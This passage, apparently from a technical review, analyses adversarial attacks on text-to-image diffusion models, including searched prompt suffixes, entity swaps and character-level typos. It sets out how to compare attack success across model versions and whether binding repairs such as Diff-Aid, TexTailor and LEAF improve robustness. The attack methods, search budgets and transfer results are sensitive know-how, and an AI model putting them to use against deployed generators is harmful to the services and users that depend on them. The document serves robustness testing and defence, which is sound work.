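| DALL·E 3 | 33.4 | 45.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Flux | 32.7 | 23.8 | 86.0 | 70.2 |
| Nova Canvas | 31.4 | 36.0 | 70.1 | 76.1 |

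Each column uses different prompts, which Xu and colleagues chose for their difficulty, so a rise or fall between columns means nothing by itself. The order of the models within a column is more useful. Flux came second on natural prompts but last on misleading ones, behind even SDXL. That result would be expected if a model that follows the whole prompt closely also draws what the misleading part describes.

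DALL·E 3 contradicts that simple explanation because it came first on both. Its usual prompt expansion may remove the irrelevant oven shapes before the image model receives them, in which case its advantage would come from rewriting rather than binding. The averages also don't show how each model did on attributes alone.

The results under attack don't support either prediction. Nova Canvas kept the most attributes but the fewest objects, while DALL·E 3 was among the best on objects and near the bottom on attributes. A model can generate the right objects under attack but give them the wrong colours, and averaging the two scores would hide this.

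Two of these models, SDXL and DF-IF, have earlier binding scores, assuming DF-IF is DeepFloyd's IF. The largest version of IF did better than SDXL on GenEval's two-colour prompts. Under attack, DF-IF did better than SDXL on objects but worse on attributes, so better binding did not come with more robust attributes in this comparison. However, two models can't establish a correlation, and Xu and colleagues may have used a different size of IF.

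Xu and colleagues point out that DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2 both with and without an attack. That is consistent with better models being more robust, but it doesn't show that the attack harmed DALL·E 3 less. A model that makes fewer errors on ordinary prompts will usually make fewer under attack too, even if the attack causes as many new errors as it does in a weaker model. The choice of surrogates can also favour some models, because a prompt that exploits one text encoder may have little effect on another.

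Seven of the eight models did worse on attributes than on objects, which seems to conflict with Shahariar and colleagues' finding that adjectives are harder to attack than nouns. Different success criteria explain much of the conflict. Shahariar and colleagues required a particular new attribute to appear, whereas robust accuracy falls whenever the requested attribute is wrong, even if the model would have got it wrong without an attack. An attacker may easily make a model lose the requested colour but struggle to make it draw a particular new one. Rewording gives similar results. When Xu and colleagues rewrote prompts in a Shakespearean style or with rare words and sentence structures, performance on attributes and positions fell most, by more than 25% for every model. They had chosen prompts whose rewritten versions fooled the surrogates, so ordinary rewordings would probably do less harm.

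### An attack that would test binding

The car and bench example allows a more direct test. A tester could search for a suffix that pushes the output for "a red car and a blue bench" towards "a green car and a blue bench", then record the colour of each object in the resulting pictures. Different colour combinations would support different conclusions about the model.

| Picture after the attack | Likely explanation |
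|---|---|
| Red car, blue bench | The suffix had no effect on the intended content |
| Red car, blue bench, green trees | The model drew the added colour without moving the original ones |
| Green car, blue bench | The added colour replaced the one assigned to the car |
| Red car, green bench | The added colour reached the wrong object |
| Blue car, red bench | The suffix disturbed the binding of the original colours |
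| Red car, no bench | The suffix caused neglect |

The green car counts as a success for the targeted attack, and the last three pictures count only for an untargeted one. If good binding protects a model, objects should lose their colours less often under attack when the model bound the original prompt reliably. If close attention to text makes a model easier to steer, green should appear more often in pictures from prompts the model follows well, perhaps on the trees as well as the car. The same experiment could show both effects.

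To compare binding with robustness, the tester would measure many such prompts and their swapped twins, then run the attack on the prompts using separate seeds. Familiar combinations, such as yellow bananas, need a separate analysis because a model can draw them correctly from learned association, which may also make them hard for a suffix to change. That association alone could produce a correlation between apparent binding and robustness. A plain "green" at the end of the prompt should serve as a control, since a reader might reasonably take it as a change to the bench's color.

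## Comparing attack success across model versions

Published attack success rates rarely show whether a new version of an image model is harder to attack than the old one, because they depend on how researchers count successes as well as on the model. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* gives three rates for a single attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a five-token suffix meant to make the model draw an unrelated object such as a pizza or a tractor. The object appeared in 17.9% of the pictures. The success rate was 29.8% with five pictures per prompt and 35.1% with ten, apparently because a prompt counted as a success if at least one of its pictures showed the object.

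The aim of the attack affects the success rate even more. ATM, the word search by Du and colleagues, succeeded on 81.2% of long prompts when any failure to show the requested object counted as a success. When *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* reran ATM on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and counted only pictures of one chosen new object, under 1% of the pictures qualified. The two rates use different definitions of success, so the gap between them doesn't show that version 2.1 almost solved the problem.

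### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison gives both versions the same test, in this order:

1. Fix the prompts, the judge, the number of pictures per prompt, the success criterion and the search budget before looking at any results.
2. Record the exact version, the sampler, the guidance scale and any prompt rewriting.
3. Measure both versions without an attack.
4. Replay on the new version the adversarial prompts that worked on the old one.
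5. Search for new adversarial prompts against the new version.

A version name may not identify a single model. Stable Diffusion 2.1 comes as a base model for smaller pictures and a further-trained model for larger ones, and Shahgir and colleagues attacked the base model. The developer of a hosted product may change the model or the prompt rewriter without changing the product's name, so the tester should record the date. Developers also withdraw old versions, but a new judge can still score pictures saved from them.

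The sampler can affect an attack's success rate even when the model stays the same. Du and colleagues report a rate of 81.2% with the DDIM sampler and 76.5% with DPM-Solver.

The search budget includes both the amount of computing and the permitted change to the prompt. With Shahgir and colleagues' settings, the search tries about 51,200 candidates for every suffix. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, the five-picture success rate rose with suffix length, from 4.3% with one added token to 21.8% with three and 29.8% with five.

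Using the same settings on two model versions doesn't guarantee equally strong searches. ATM did best with 100 steps and worse with 50 or 150, and the best number could differ for another model. If a tester tunes the search on the old version and reuses the settings, the new version may look safer only because the settings suit it less well. Tuning on both versions, with separate prompts and the same number of trials, avoids this. Reporting success at several search lengths also helps, since one version may break quickly and the other only after a long search.

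Searches that score pictures can also find prompts that cause errors in the scoring model rather than the generator. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, used image classifiers to look for prompts that make a requested object disappear. At first, most of the apparent failures were classifier errors on pictures that did contain the object. They then combined several classifiers, including one trained on outlines alone, and people confirmed that the generator was at fault in over 80% of cases. The final scoring should therefore not rely on the model that guided the search, and people should check a sample of pictures from each model version.

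### Replaying old prompts and searching for new ones

Replaying old prompts on a new version takes little effort, because the tester already has them, but it makes the new version look safer than it is. Suppose a tester takes 200 suffixes that all worked on the old version, and 60 of them work on the new one. The success rate has fallen from 100% to 30%, but the 100% was guaranteed because the tester chose only suffixes that worked. The search also adapted the suffixes to the old version's weaknesses and was never run on the new version.

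Part of the apparent improvement comes from luck. A suffix that produces the target in 40% of pictures has a 32% chance of passing a three-of-five rule. If it passes once, its chance of passing again on the same model with new seeds is still 32%. The tester should therefore also replay the suffixes on the old version with fresh seeds and use that result as the baseline.

Only a new search can solve the first problem; fresh seeds can't. One of the new searches can start from the old suffixes, in case the weakness has only shifted slightly, and the others can start from scratch. Replaying the old prompts is still useful. If they keep working, the update didn't remove the weakness, and people who share such prompts can go on using them.

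*On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* reports that object-swapping suffixes succeeded more than 81.8% of the time on two open models, apparently Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, when the search used the model under attack. Suffixes found on version 1.4 succeeded 50.4% of the time on 2.1, so testing only those suffixes would have understated the weakness of version 2.1 by about 30 points.

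### Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1

Shahgir and colleagues ran their entity-swapping search separately on these two versions, using the same 100 handwritten pairs. As before, a target counts as easy to draw if the unattacked model gets it right at least 90% of the time.

| Target easy to draw? | Target nearer the default? | 1.4: pairs | 1.4: success | 2.1: pairs | 2.1: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
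| Yes | Yes | 19 | 55.3% | 27 | 60.0% |
| Yes | No | 24 | 25.0% | 31 | 17.1% |
| No | Yes | 31 | 11.9% | 23 | 17.4% |
| No | No | 26 | 6.2% | 19 | 4.7% |
| All pairs | | 100 | 21.8% | 100 | 26.4% |

The newer version was slightly easier to attack overall, by 4.6 points. Changing the sampler shifted ATM's results by about as much. With only 100 pairs, chance could well produce a difference of this size.

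If the difference is real, better drawing may explain it. Version 2.1 could easily draw 58 of the targets, while version 1.4 could easily draw only 43. If the pairs on 2.1 had been spread over the four groups in the same proportions as on 1.4, the attacks' overall success rate on 2.1 would have been 22.1%, almost the same as on 1.4. Within the groups, attacks succeeded more often on 2.1 than on 1.4 when the target was near the default, and less often when it wasn't. This fits the prediction that a more capable model is easier to steer towards a new object, although groups of 19 to 31 pairs are too small to confirm it.

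Shahgir and colleagues also write that the two versions had similar levels of asymmetry, meaning that swaps worked better in one direction than in the other. The table allows a rough check. Reversing a pair turns a target near the default into one far from it, and each version has 50 targets of each kind, so the set seems to consist of 50 pairs in both directions. On version 1.4, attacks succeeded 28% of the time towards the default and 15% away from it. On version 2.1, the figures were 40% and 12%. Both versions were asymmetric, but the gap was 13 points on version 1.4 and 28 on version 2.1. With only 50 pairs, that difference may be due to chance.

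The replay results were very different from those of the fresh searches.

| Suffix found on | Used on 1.4 | Used on 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 21.8% | "did not work" |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | "did not work" | 26.4% |

Shahgir and colleagues don't report a rate for the two failures or say how many suffixes they tried. Even so, a tester who only replayed old suffixes would have reported that version 2.1 resists entity swaps, although searching for new suffixes succeeded about a quarter of the time.

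The failure to transfer is surprising because many of these suffixes name the target in ordinary words, which both text encoders should recognise. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* also reports a conflicting result, a 50.4% transfer rate between the same two versions. The search methods could explain some of this difference. That paper's search allows only whole English words, and it moves a single vector for the whole prompt towards the vector for a sentence naming the target and the vector for a picture of it. Shahgir and colleagues allow word fragments and match the vectors at all 77 positions, which may tie a suffix more closely to the details of one encoder. The conclusion that suffixes don't transfer between these versions therefore holds for one search method at most.

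The same paper also reports that simply adding the target object's name to the original prompt doesn't achieve the transfer.

### Is the encoders' training data the cause?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 as its text encoder, while version 2.1 uses OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which other researchers trained on different data. Shahgir and colleagues write that the two encoders have the same architecture and parameter count. They infer from this and the failed transfer that training data probably matters most to whether an attack succeeds.

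The two encoders are not the same size. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention the larger vectors of ViT-H/14 when they compare it with ViT-L/14. *PromptSafe* (2025), which trains extra prompt vectors for Stable Diffusion, also describes the encoders of versions 1.4 and 2 as having mismatched dimensions. CLIP ViT-L/14's text encoder has 12 layers and vectors of length 768, and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14's has 24 layers and vectors of length 1,024. For an encoder of this type with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the number of parameters is roughly

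$$12Ld^2 + Vd$$

With CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, this gives about 123 million parameters for version 1.4's encoder and 353 million, nearly three times as many, for version 2.1's.

The training data may still be the main cause, but the failed transfer can't show this because the two versions' encoders also differ in depth and width, and their image networks differ too. A better test would compare two encoders of the same size trained on different data, then two of different sizes trained on the same data. The tester could start without generating images, by searching for a suffix on one encoder and checking whether it also moves the other encoder's output towards the target sentence.

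Later models offer another test because several reuse the old encoder. *PromptGuard* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 share CLIP ViT-L/14. The table's other rows come from *SafeGuider* (2025), for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1, and *PROMPTMINER* (2025), for SDXL Turbo and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Model | CLIP ViT-L | OpenCLIP | T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | yes | no | no |
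| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | no | ViT-H | no |
| SDXL Turbo | yes | ViT-G | no |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | yes | ViT-G | yes |
| FLUX.1 | yes | no | yes |

If the text encoder determines whether a suffix transfers, suffixes from version 1.4 should work nearly as well on 1.5, fail on 2.1 and perhaps work in part on SDXL Turbo. Version 2.1 is the only model in the table without 1.4's encoder, so the failure to transfer from 1.4 to 2.1 could be a poor guide to whether suffixes will transfer to later updates.

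Attacks that alter an input picture instead of the prompt do seem to carry over to newer versions. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that pictures altered to attack Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 also work easily against 2.1, and concludes that the newer version inherited its predecessors' defects. These attacks don't change the prompt, so the result is consistent with the text encoder stopping the suffixes.

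### Closed models and later versions

The evidence of transfer to closed models is thin. Du and colleagues gave randomly selected ATM prompts to Midjourney and DALL·E 2 and showed pictures in which the attack seems to have worked. They don't report how many prompts failed, or how often either model draws such objects correctly without an attack. Some of the prompts also ask for something odd, such as one sent to DALL·E 2 that began as a description of clogs but now opens with "a type of camouflage with a long, rigid beak".

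Shahgir and colleagues report that suffixes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 didn't work on DALL·E 3, and suggest that its architecture and training data differ. But DALL·E 3 usually expands prompts, so the suffixes may never have reached the image model in their original form.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues provide the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison for a newer pair of open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. They searched separately on each model for damaging character edits, using the same captions, edit limits and metric, CLIPScore. The table gives the average score between the original caption and the picture, so a lower score means a worse match.

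| Characters changed | COCO: SD 1.5 | COCO: SDXL | Flickr30k: SD 1.5 | Flickr30k: SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.90 | 33.27 | 33.85 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 28.33 | 30.72 | 31.24 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 24.65 | 27.71 | 28.30 |

Changing two characters lowered SDXL's score by 7.3 points on the COCO captions and Stable Diffusion 1.5's by 8.5, so SDXL was somewhat more robust on that set. On the Flickr30k captions, both models lost 5.6 points. A second score, which compares the generated picture with the original photograph, shows the same pattern.

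The search was harder with SDXL because the same few edits had to disturb two encoders, and the search maximised the average effect on both. That is a fair test of the whole model under a fixed limit on edits, but it doesn't show that either encoder is more robust. Average CLIPScores also can't be converted into a success rate.

Other studies that include later models measure something else. *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* tests SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 on altered prompts, but it compares two ways of training each model, not one model with the other. Vemishetty (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, compares Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with two forms of 3.5 Large and two Janus Pro models. The test uses prompts for simple shapes in given places, without any attack. The *Qwen-Image Technical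 Report* (2025) compares Qwen-Image with Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and GPT Image 1, also on benchmarks without attacks. Shen and colleagues test FLUX.1 and DALL·E 3, but only with reworded prompts. Xu and colleagues test eight generators, including Flux and DALL·E 3, but they use prompts selected on other models, so those results come from replay.

Like-for-like results from fresh searches extend only to SDXL, a model from 2023. No published series seems to extend to Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX, Qwen-Image or the current closed generators, so it is unknown whether these models resist a search better than their predecessors.

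### A worked comparison

Until such results exist, testers who want to compare two versions have to run the comparison themselves, and the figures they get can appear to contradict one another. Suppose a tester gives the same 100 prompts to two versions of a model. The old version draws 60 correctly before the attack and 45 after it, while the new one draws 90 and 60. Suppose also that the attack never turns a wrong picture into a right one. Conditional attack success is then

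$$\frac{\text{prompts right before and wrong after}}{\text{prompts right before}}$$

which is 15 out of 60, or 25%, for the old version and 30 out of 90, or 33%, for the new one.

| Measure | Old | New | What it tells the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 60% | 90% | How well the version works in ordinary use |
| Right after the attack | 45% | 60% | How often users get the right picture from attacked prompts |
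| Right before, wrong after | 15% | 30% | How many failures the attack adds per 100 prompts |
| Conditional attack success | 25% | 33% | How likely the attack is to break a prompt that worked |

The new version does better in the second row, which is the one to use when choosing a version for a service that receives many misspelled or hostile prompts. It does worse in the last row, which shows whether the update made correct pictures harder to spoil.

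The tester needs results for each prompt to calculate conditional attack success, because an altered prompt sometimes produces a correct picture where the original failed. If 4 of the new version's 60 correct pictures after the attack came from prompts it had failed before, then only 56 of the 90 prompts it originally got right still produced correct pictures. Conditional attack success would then be 34 out of 90, or 38%, with the same totals.

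Some prompts would also have failed on a second run without any attack, because of the seed. The tester can measure this by rerunning the unaltered prompts on the seeds used for the attack. If the old version lost 12% of its correct prompts in this rerun and the new one lost 5%, the attack would account for about 13 percentage points on the old version and 28 on the new.

The higher conditional rate could also come from the 30 prompts that only the new version can draw. The table shows one possible set of results for individual prompts.

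| Right before the attack | Right after the attack | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | Both versions | 39 |
| Both versions | New version only | 9 |
| Both versions | Old version only | 6 |
| Both versions | Neither | 6 |
| New version only | New version only | 12 |
| New version only | Neither | 18 |
| Neither | Neither | 10 |

On the 60 prompts that both versions drew correctly at first, the attack broke 15 (25%) on the old version and 12 (20%) on the new. On the 30 extra prompts that only the new version drew correctly, it broke 18 (60%). In this case, the update made the model slightly more robust on the shared prompts and added others that it can only just draw. The rate on shared prompts is worth reporting alongside the overall rate but shouldn't replace it, because the shared prompts exclude those that only the new version can draw.

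Because both versions receive the same prompts, the confidence interval should be paired. For the difference in prompts drawn correctly after the attack, only the prompts on which the versions disagree matter. Let $b$ be the number that only the new version gets right, $c$ the number that only the old one gets right, and $n$ the total. The 95% interval is approximately

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

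Here $b$ is 21 and $c$ is 6, so the new version is ahead by 15 points, with an interval of about 5 to 25. If the tester had wrongly treated the results as coming from two separate sets of prompts, the interval would have been about 1 to 29.

A bootstrap works for the difference in conditional attack success, but that formula doesn't, because the two rates have different denominators. Each round of the bootstrap draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all four results for each prompt, and recalculates the difference between the two rates. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences from, say, 10,000 rounds.

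For the counts in the table, the difference is 8 points, with an interval of roughly −5 to 21. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the new version draws more prompts correctly under attack, but not that the attack breaks a larger share of the prompts that version could draw. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 700 prompts at the same proportions.

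## Improving binding and testing whether robustness follows

When an attack breaks many prompts, a developer can try to repair the model and rerun the tests. Most published repairs target ordinary mistakes, such as drawing a blue car when the prompt asks for a red one, and researchers usually evaluate them on unaltered prompts. Testing whether such a repair also makes attacks harder requires a separate experiment.

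### Repairs to attention and text encodings

*Attend-and-Excite* (2023) checks how much attention each object word receives at each denoising step. If "bench" receives little attention anywhere in the picture, the method adjusts the latent to increase that attention before the U-Net continues. This requires no retraining, but computing the gradients slows generation. Because the method works on object words, it mainly reduces neglect, though colours also improve as a side effect.

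In *ODC*, Kamali, Azam and colleagues (2026) describe two later methods that address binding more directly. CONFORM separates the attention maps of different objects and keeps each attribute's map close to its object's. ToMe merges related tokens, such as "red" and "car", into one composite token.

Their own method corrects the text encoding instead. It draws a first picture, then uses a vision-language model to represent the picture and the prompt as vectors in the same space. It looks for whatever the picture contains that the prompt doesn't account for, which is the part of the picture's vector at right angles to the prompt's:

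$$v_{\text{orth}} = v_{\text{img}} - \frac{v_{\text{img}}\cdot v_{\text{text}}}{\lVert v_{\text{text}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\text{text}}$$

The method finds the closest matches to this leftover in a list of over 300,000 words and phrases. It then reduces their influence on the prompt's encoding and generates a second image. Kamali and colleagues report CLIP scores up to 5.4% higher than the unrepaired model's, and a 4.5% advantage over competing methods on T2I-CompBench's complex prompts.

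The method has to generate every picture twice, and it may miss the errors that matter most for binding. If the shared space resembles CLIP's, a picture with the two colours swapped will have nearly the same vector as a correct one, so there will be little leftover to remove. A higher CLIP score wouldn't rule out such a swap.

### Diff-Aid, step by step

Diffusion transformers such as FLUX.1 process text and image together, so newer repairs adjust the text vectors inside the network. *Diff-Aid* adds a small trained module to every transformer block and leaves the original model unchanged. Generation then works as follows:

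1. Before a block's joint attention, the module reads the current vector $c$ of each text token.
2. It calculates a coefficient for that token, $\alpha = \tanh(cW_l)\,\sigma(cW_g)$. The first factor can be positive or negative, and the second is a gate that can bring the coefficient close to zero.
3. It replaces the vector with $(1+\alpha)\,c$. A coefficient of 1 would double the token's signal, −1 would remove it, and 0 leaves it alone.
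4. The block runs with the rescaled vectors, and the next block's module calculates new coefficients. The whole sequence repeats at every denoising step.

For the prompt "a red cat sitting on a blue chair in a sunny garden", the coefficients for "cat" and "chair" were high throughout. The coefficients for "red" and "blue" were highest in the early and late blocks, and those for words describing relations stayed near zero.

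The modules were trained on 77,252 pictures paired with prompts, using a penalty for large coefficients. Training took about six hours on eight H100 processors for FLUX.1-dev and four and a half for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On FLUX, the modules increase the number of parameters by 1.5% and the time per picture from 5.75 to 5.83 seconds.

| Test | FLUX.1-dev | With Diff-Aid | SD 3.5 Large | With Diff-Aid |
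|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench | 0.4739 | 0.5006 | 0.4980 | 0.5249 |
| DPG-Bench | 83.67 | 87.14 | 76.40 | 79.32 |
| GenEval | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The T2I-CompBench and DPG-Bench comparisons used the same prompts and seeds with and without the modules. But the gain of about 0.027 on T2I-CompBench covers more than binding. The two baseline scores equal the unweighted average of eight category scores that Li and colleagues report for the same models, and only three of those categories test binding. If FLUX's gain came entirely from those three, they would have risen by about 7 points out of 100 on average. Binding could also have stayed the same while the other categories improved.

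Two comparisons suggest that the design of the modules matters. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with few extra parameters, raised FLUX's GenEval score from 0.676 to 0.683, while a small version of Diff-Aid with a similar number of parameters raised it to 0.709. Setting all negative coefficients to zero reduced the small version's score to 0.692, so about half of its gain depended on weakening some words.

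When people compared Diff-Aid's images with plain FLUX's, 44.5% of votes favored Diff-Aid, 15.8% favored FLUX, and the rest were ties. However, they were choosing the better image, and a model can produce images people prefer without following prompts more closely. For example, two methods that trained FLUX with a reward matched the small version of Diff-Aid on an automatic preference score but scored slightly below plain FLUX on GenEval, which tests prompt following.

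*Diff-Aid* also reports failures. Neither FLUX nor the repaired version could draw exactly five stop signs or reliably arrange a dog, a teddy bear, a horse and a vase as requested. Ambiguous phrases such as "hot dog" remained difficult. The modules only rescale text vectors, so they can't supply visual knowledge that the frozen model lacks.

### Binding scores with TexTailor

TexTailor is a simpler repair that requires no training. It multiplies the text vectors by 1.5 in four or five chosen blocks. Li and colleagues chose the blocks by doubling the text vectors in one block at a time and looking for a region where colour, shape and position all improved. A user can scale the whole prompt or only selected words, such as the colours. The table gives results for scaling the whole prompt, as percentages.

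| Test | SD 3.5 | Repaired | FLUX.1-dev | Repaired | Qwen-Image | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 72.8 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 78.0 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 55.9 | 67.4 | 49.1 | 54.8 | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 74.7 | 84.3 | 64.9 | 69.8 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| GenEval, two colours | 47.5 | 48.3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 73.3 | 79.8 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the colour score on T2I-CompBench rose by almost 8 points, but the score on GenEval's two-colour prompts rose by less than 1. With GenEval's usual 400 pictures for this task, that gain amounts to 3 more correct pictures, compared with 12 for FLUX and 26 for Qwen-Image. The two benchmarks use different prompts, and T2I-CompBench's scorer tolerates extra objects in the wrong colours. The share of pictures with both requested objects rose from 89% to 97%. Stronger text may therefore have added objects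 and colours on Stable Diffusion 3.5 without often correcting which colour went where.

The eight category scores for the repaired FLUX also average 0.5006, the same as Diff-Aid's total. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 they average 0.550, higher than Diff-Aid's 0.525. The TexTailor abstract gives a rise from 56.92% to 63.00% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the average of the published category scores rises from 49.8% to 55.0%.

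TexTailor slightly lowered both measures of picture quality on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The choice of blocks also matters less than the method's description might suggest. Scaling five random blocks gave more than half the gain of scaling the chosen ones, raising FLUX's colour score to 76.2, but scaling every block reduced the score to 23.6. Li and colleagues say the method still can't render very complex prompts perfectly.

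### Refining prompts and improving captions

Another approach revises the prompt until a picture passes a check, without changing the image model. In the method by Sameti and colleagues, a language model first lists the phrases in the prompt, such as "red car". In each round it writes 50 new prompts, and FLUX.1-schnell generates images from them. A version of CLIP that matches phrases to parts of a picture then scores the images against the whole prompt and each phrase. The method keeps the 20 best prompts, and the language model uses their scores to write the next 50.

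After ten rounds, the score based on BLIP's answers for 200 T2I-CompBench prompts had risen from 0.865 to 0.955, and GPT-4o's rating from 0.717 to 0.810. A similar loop that checks only the whole prompt reached 0.925 and 0.744, so scoring individual phrases explains only part of the gain. The loop also has an advantage over plain FLUX because it selects its result from at least 500 pictures, while plain FLUX generates only one. A fairer control would generate 500 pictures from the original prompt with different seeds and keep the one with the highest score. Sameti and colleagues say the main limitations are errors in the list of phrases and the reliance on CLIP.

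Training on fuller captions addresses the problem earlier, because the captions specify which object in each picture is red. Developers now often generate these captions with vision-language models, which sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture. In *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that differences in caption quality persistently affected a model's images after fine-tuning. A longer caption that gives the bench the wrong colour could therefore make binding worse. They studied noise in training captions, so their results don't show how a model responds to a user's typo.

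### Why better binding may not protect against attacks

A binding benchmark measures how often a repair helps on ordinary prompts. Its average score can rise even if the model does just as badly as before on the prompts it handles worst, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

Some repairs could also help the attacker. When TexTailor scales the whole prompt, it strengthens every word in an adversarial suffix along with the user's own words. If the suffix contains "bicycle", TexTailor strengthens that word as well as "bench". Prompt refinement has a similar weakness, because the language model would probably include the bicycle in its list of phrases to satisfy.

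Diff-Aid's effect is harder to predict because its modules learned from ordinary prompts. They might reduce the influence of a string such as "titanic tycoon cottages caleb dojo" because the words contribute little to a normal description, or increase the influence of "cottages" because it names an object.

Typos pose a different problem because Diff-Aid and TexTailor both act after the text encoder. If a misspelling has removed most of the information about the bench from the encoding, making the encoded vectors larger won't restore it.

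These repairs could also plausibly help. If an attacker adds "green" to the prompt for a red car, strengthening "red" more than "green" might keep the car red. A tester could check this with TexTailor, which can scale selected words.

### Defences against altered prompts

In their survey of papers up to June 2024, Zhang and colleagues called robustness to noisy prompts underexplored and reported finding no defences against prompts with added or altered characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues have since published one, LEAF, which trains CLIP's text encoder to resist such changes.

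LEAF trains the new encoder $f_\theta$ to give a misspelled caption $S'$ the encoding that the original CLIP gives the correct caption $S$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{S'_i}\ \lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i) - f_\theta(S'_i)\rVert^2$$

Because of the maximum, LEAF trains on the most damaging misspelling it can find. To search quickly, it puts a space at each of 50 random positions in the caption and keeps the position where this changes the encoding most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that changes the encoding most. Attacking a batch of 128 captions took about 3 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough search that produced almost the same robustness.

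Training raised CLIP's accuracy at sorting news texts by topic from 44.5% to about 63% when a search could change one character in the headline or summary. Training on random character changes, without searching for harmful ones, achieved more than half of that improvement. Without the rule against creating new English words, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, presumably because the encoder learned to ignore real differences between words.

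The new encoders also helped SDXL. With two characters changed in each of the paper's five example captions, all five pictures now resembled the originals, though one had the wrong number of objects. The larger test doesn't show whether colours stayed on the right objects, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues scored it with CLIPScore.

There is no particular reason to expect LEAF to improve binding, because its target is the original CLIP's encoding, including any weakness in how that encoding represents attributes. When the researchers tried to reconstruct captions from their encodings, LEAF raised the share of words recovered from 34% to 46% for the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Word order remained poor, which they suggest may reflect CLIP's bag-of-words behaviour. So an encoder can become more robust to typos while still representing word order badly.

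LEAF is also trained only on changes to characters, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test it against a searched suffix of whole words. They tested image generation only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* trains SDXL and the slightly later Stable Diffusion 3 to handle altered prompts. Defences for harmless prompts exist, but these results don't show how well they would work on FLUX.2 or the current commercial systems.

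A spelling corrector needs fewer resources and can work with any image model. It would turn "bnech" back into "bench", but it would leave "and a vulture" alone because those words are spelled correctly. It could also change "beach" to "bench" when the user wants a beach. A tester should also run it on unaltered prompts to count how many pictures it makes worse.

Zhang and colleagues also question whether a model should ignore every typo. If a change makes the main object's name unreadable, a different picture may be reasonable. They suggest testing changes to less important words, such as "helloo" for "hello". For the car and the bench, doubling a letter in "and" would be a fair test, since no reader would expect it to change either object.

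### Switching a repair on and off

Each half of the experiment that would connect binding to robustness already exists. Li and colleagues compared binding with a repair on and off, using unaltered prompts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked the same image model with its old and new text encoders, but they didn't measure binding. A tester could combine the two designs on FLUX.1-dev:

1. Write prompts with two objects in two colours, together with their swapped twins, and set aside one group of seeds for choosing among them.
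2. Measure binding with Diff-Aid off and on, using the same new seeds in both settings.
3. Search for adversarial prompts separately in each setting, with equal budgets and the same permitted changes.
4. Draw the final pictures with fresh seeds and have a judge who doesn't know the setting name the colour of each object.
5. Record misbinding, neglect and conditional attack success for both settings.
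6. Try each adversarial prompt in the other setting too, to see whether the repair stops old attacks or only changes which ones work.

The search in the third step must score the generated images. The query-free attack and the entity-swapping attack use only the text encoder, which Diff-Aid doesn't change. Either attack would therefore find the same prompts with or without Diff-Aid, apart from random variation, and wouldn't adapt to the repair. LEAF is easier to test in this respect because it changes the encoder.

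Scoring pictures makes the experiment slow. With 100 prompts, two settings and 500 pictures per search, the tester would generate 100,000 pictures. At about 5.8 seconds each, that takes roughly 160 hours on one processor, not counting the time for gradients or judging. FLUX.1-schnell needs only 4 denoising steps instead of 28, and Diff-Aid also improved its preference scores. The tester could use this model for a pilot after confirming that Diff-Aid improves its binding too.

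If binding improves and conditional attack success falls, the repair may have changed something besides binding, so the test needs a control. The LoRA version of FLUX is a good candidate because it was trained on the same pictures but its GenEval score barely rose. If attacks on it also succeed less often, the extra training is a likelier cause than better binding.

TexTailor allows a more specific check. The tester can run the attack with only the original prompt's words scaled, then again with the suffix scaled too. If the repair protects the picture only when the suffix isn't scaled, the benefit comes from giving the user's words more weight than the attacker's. A deployed system couldn't rely on that, because it wouldn't know where the user's words end.
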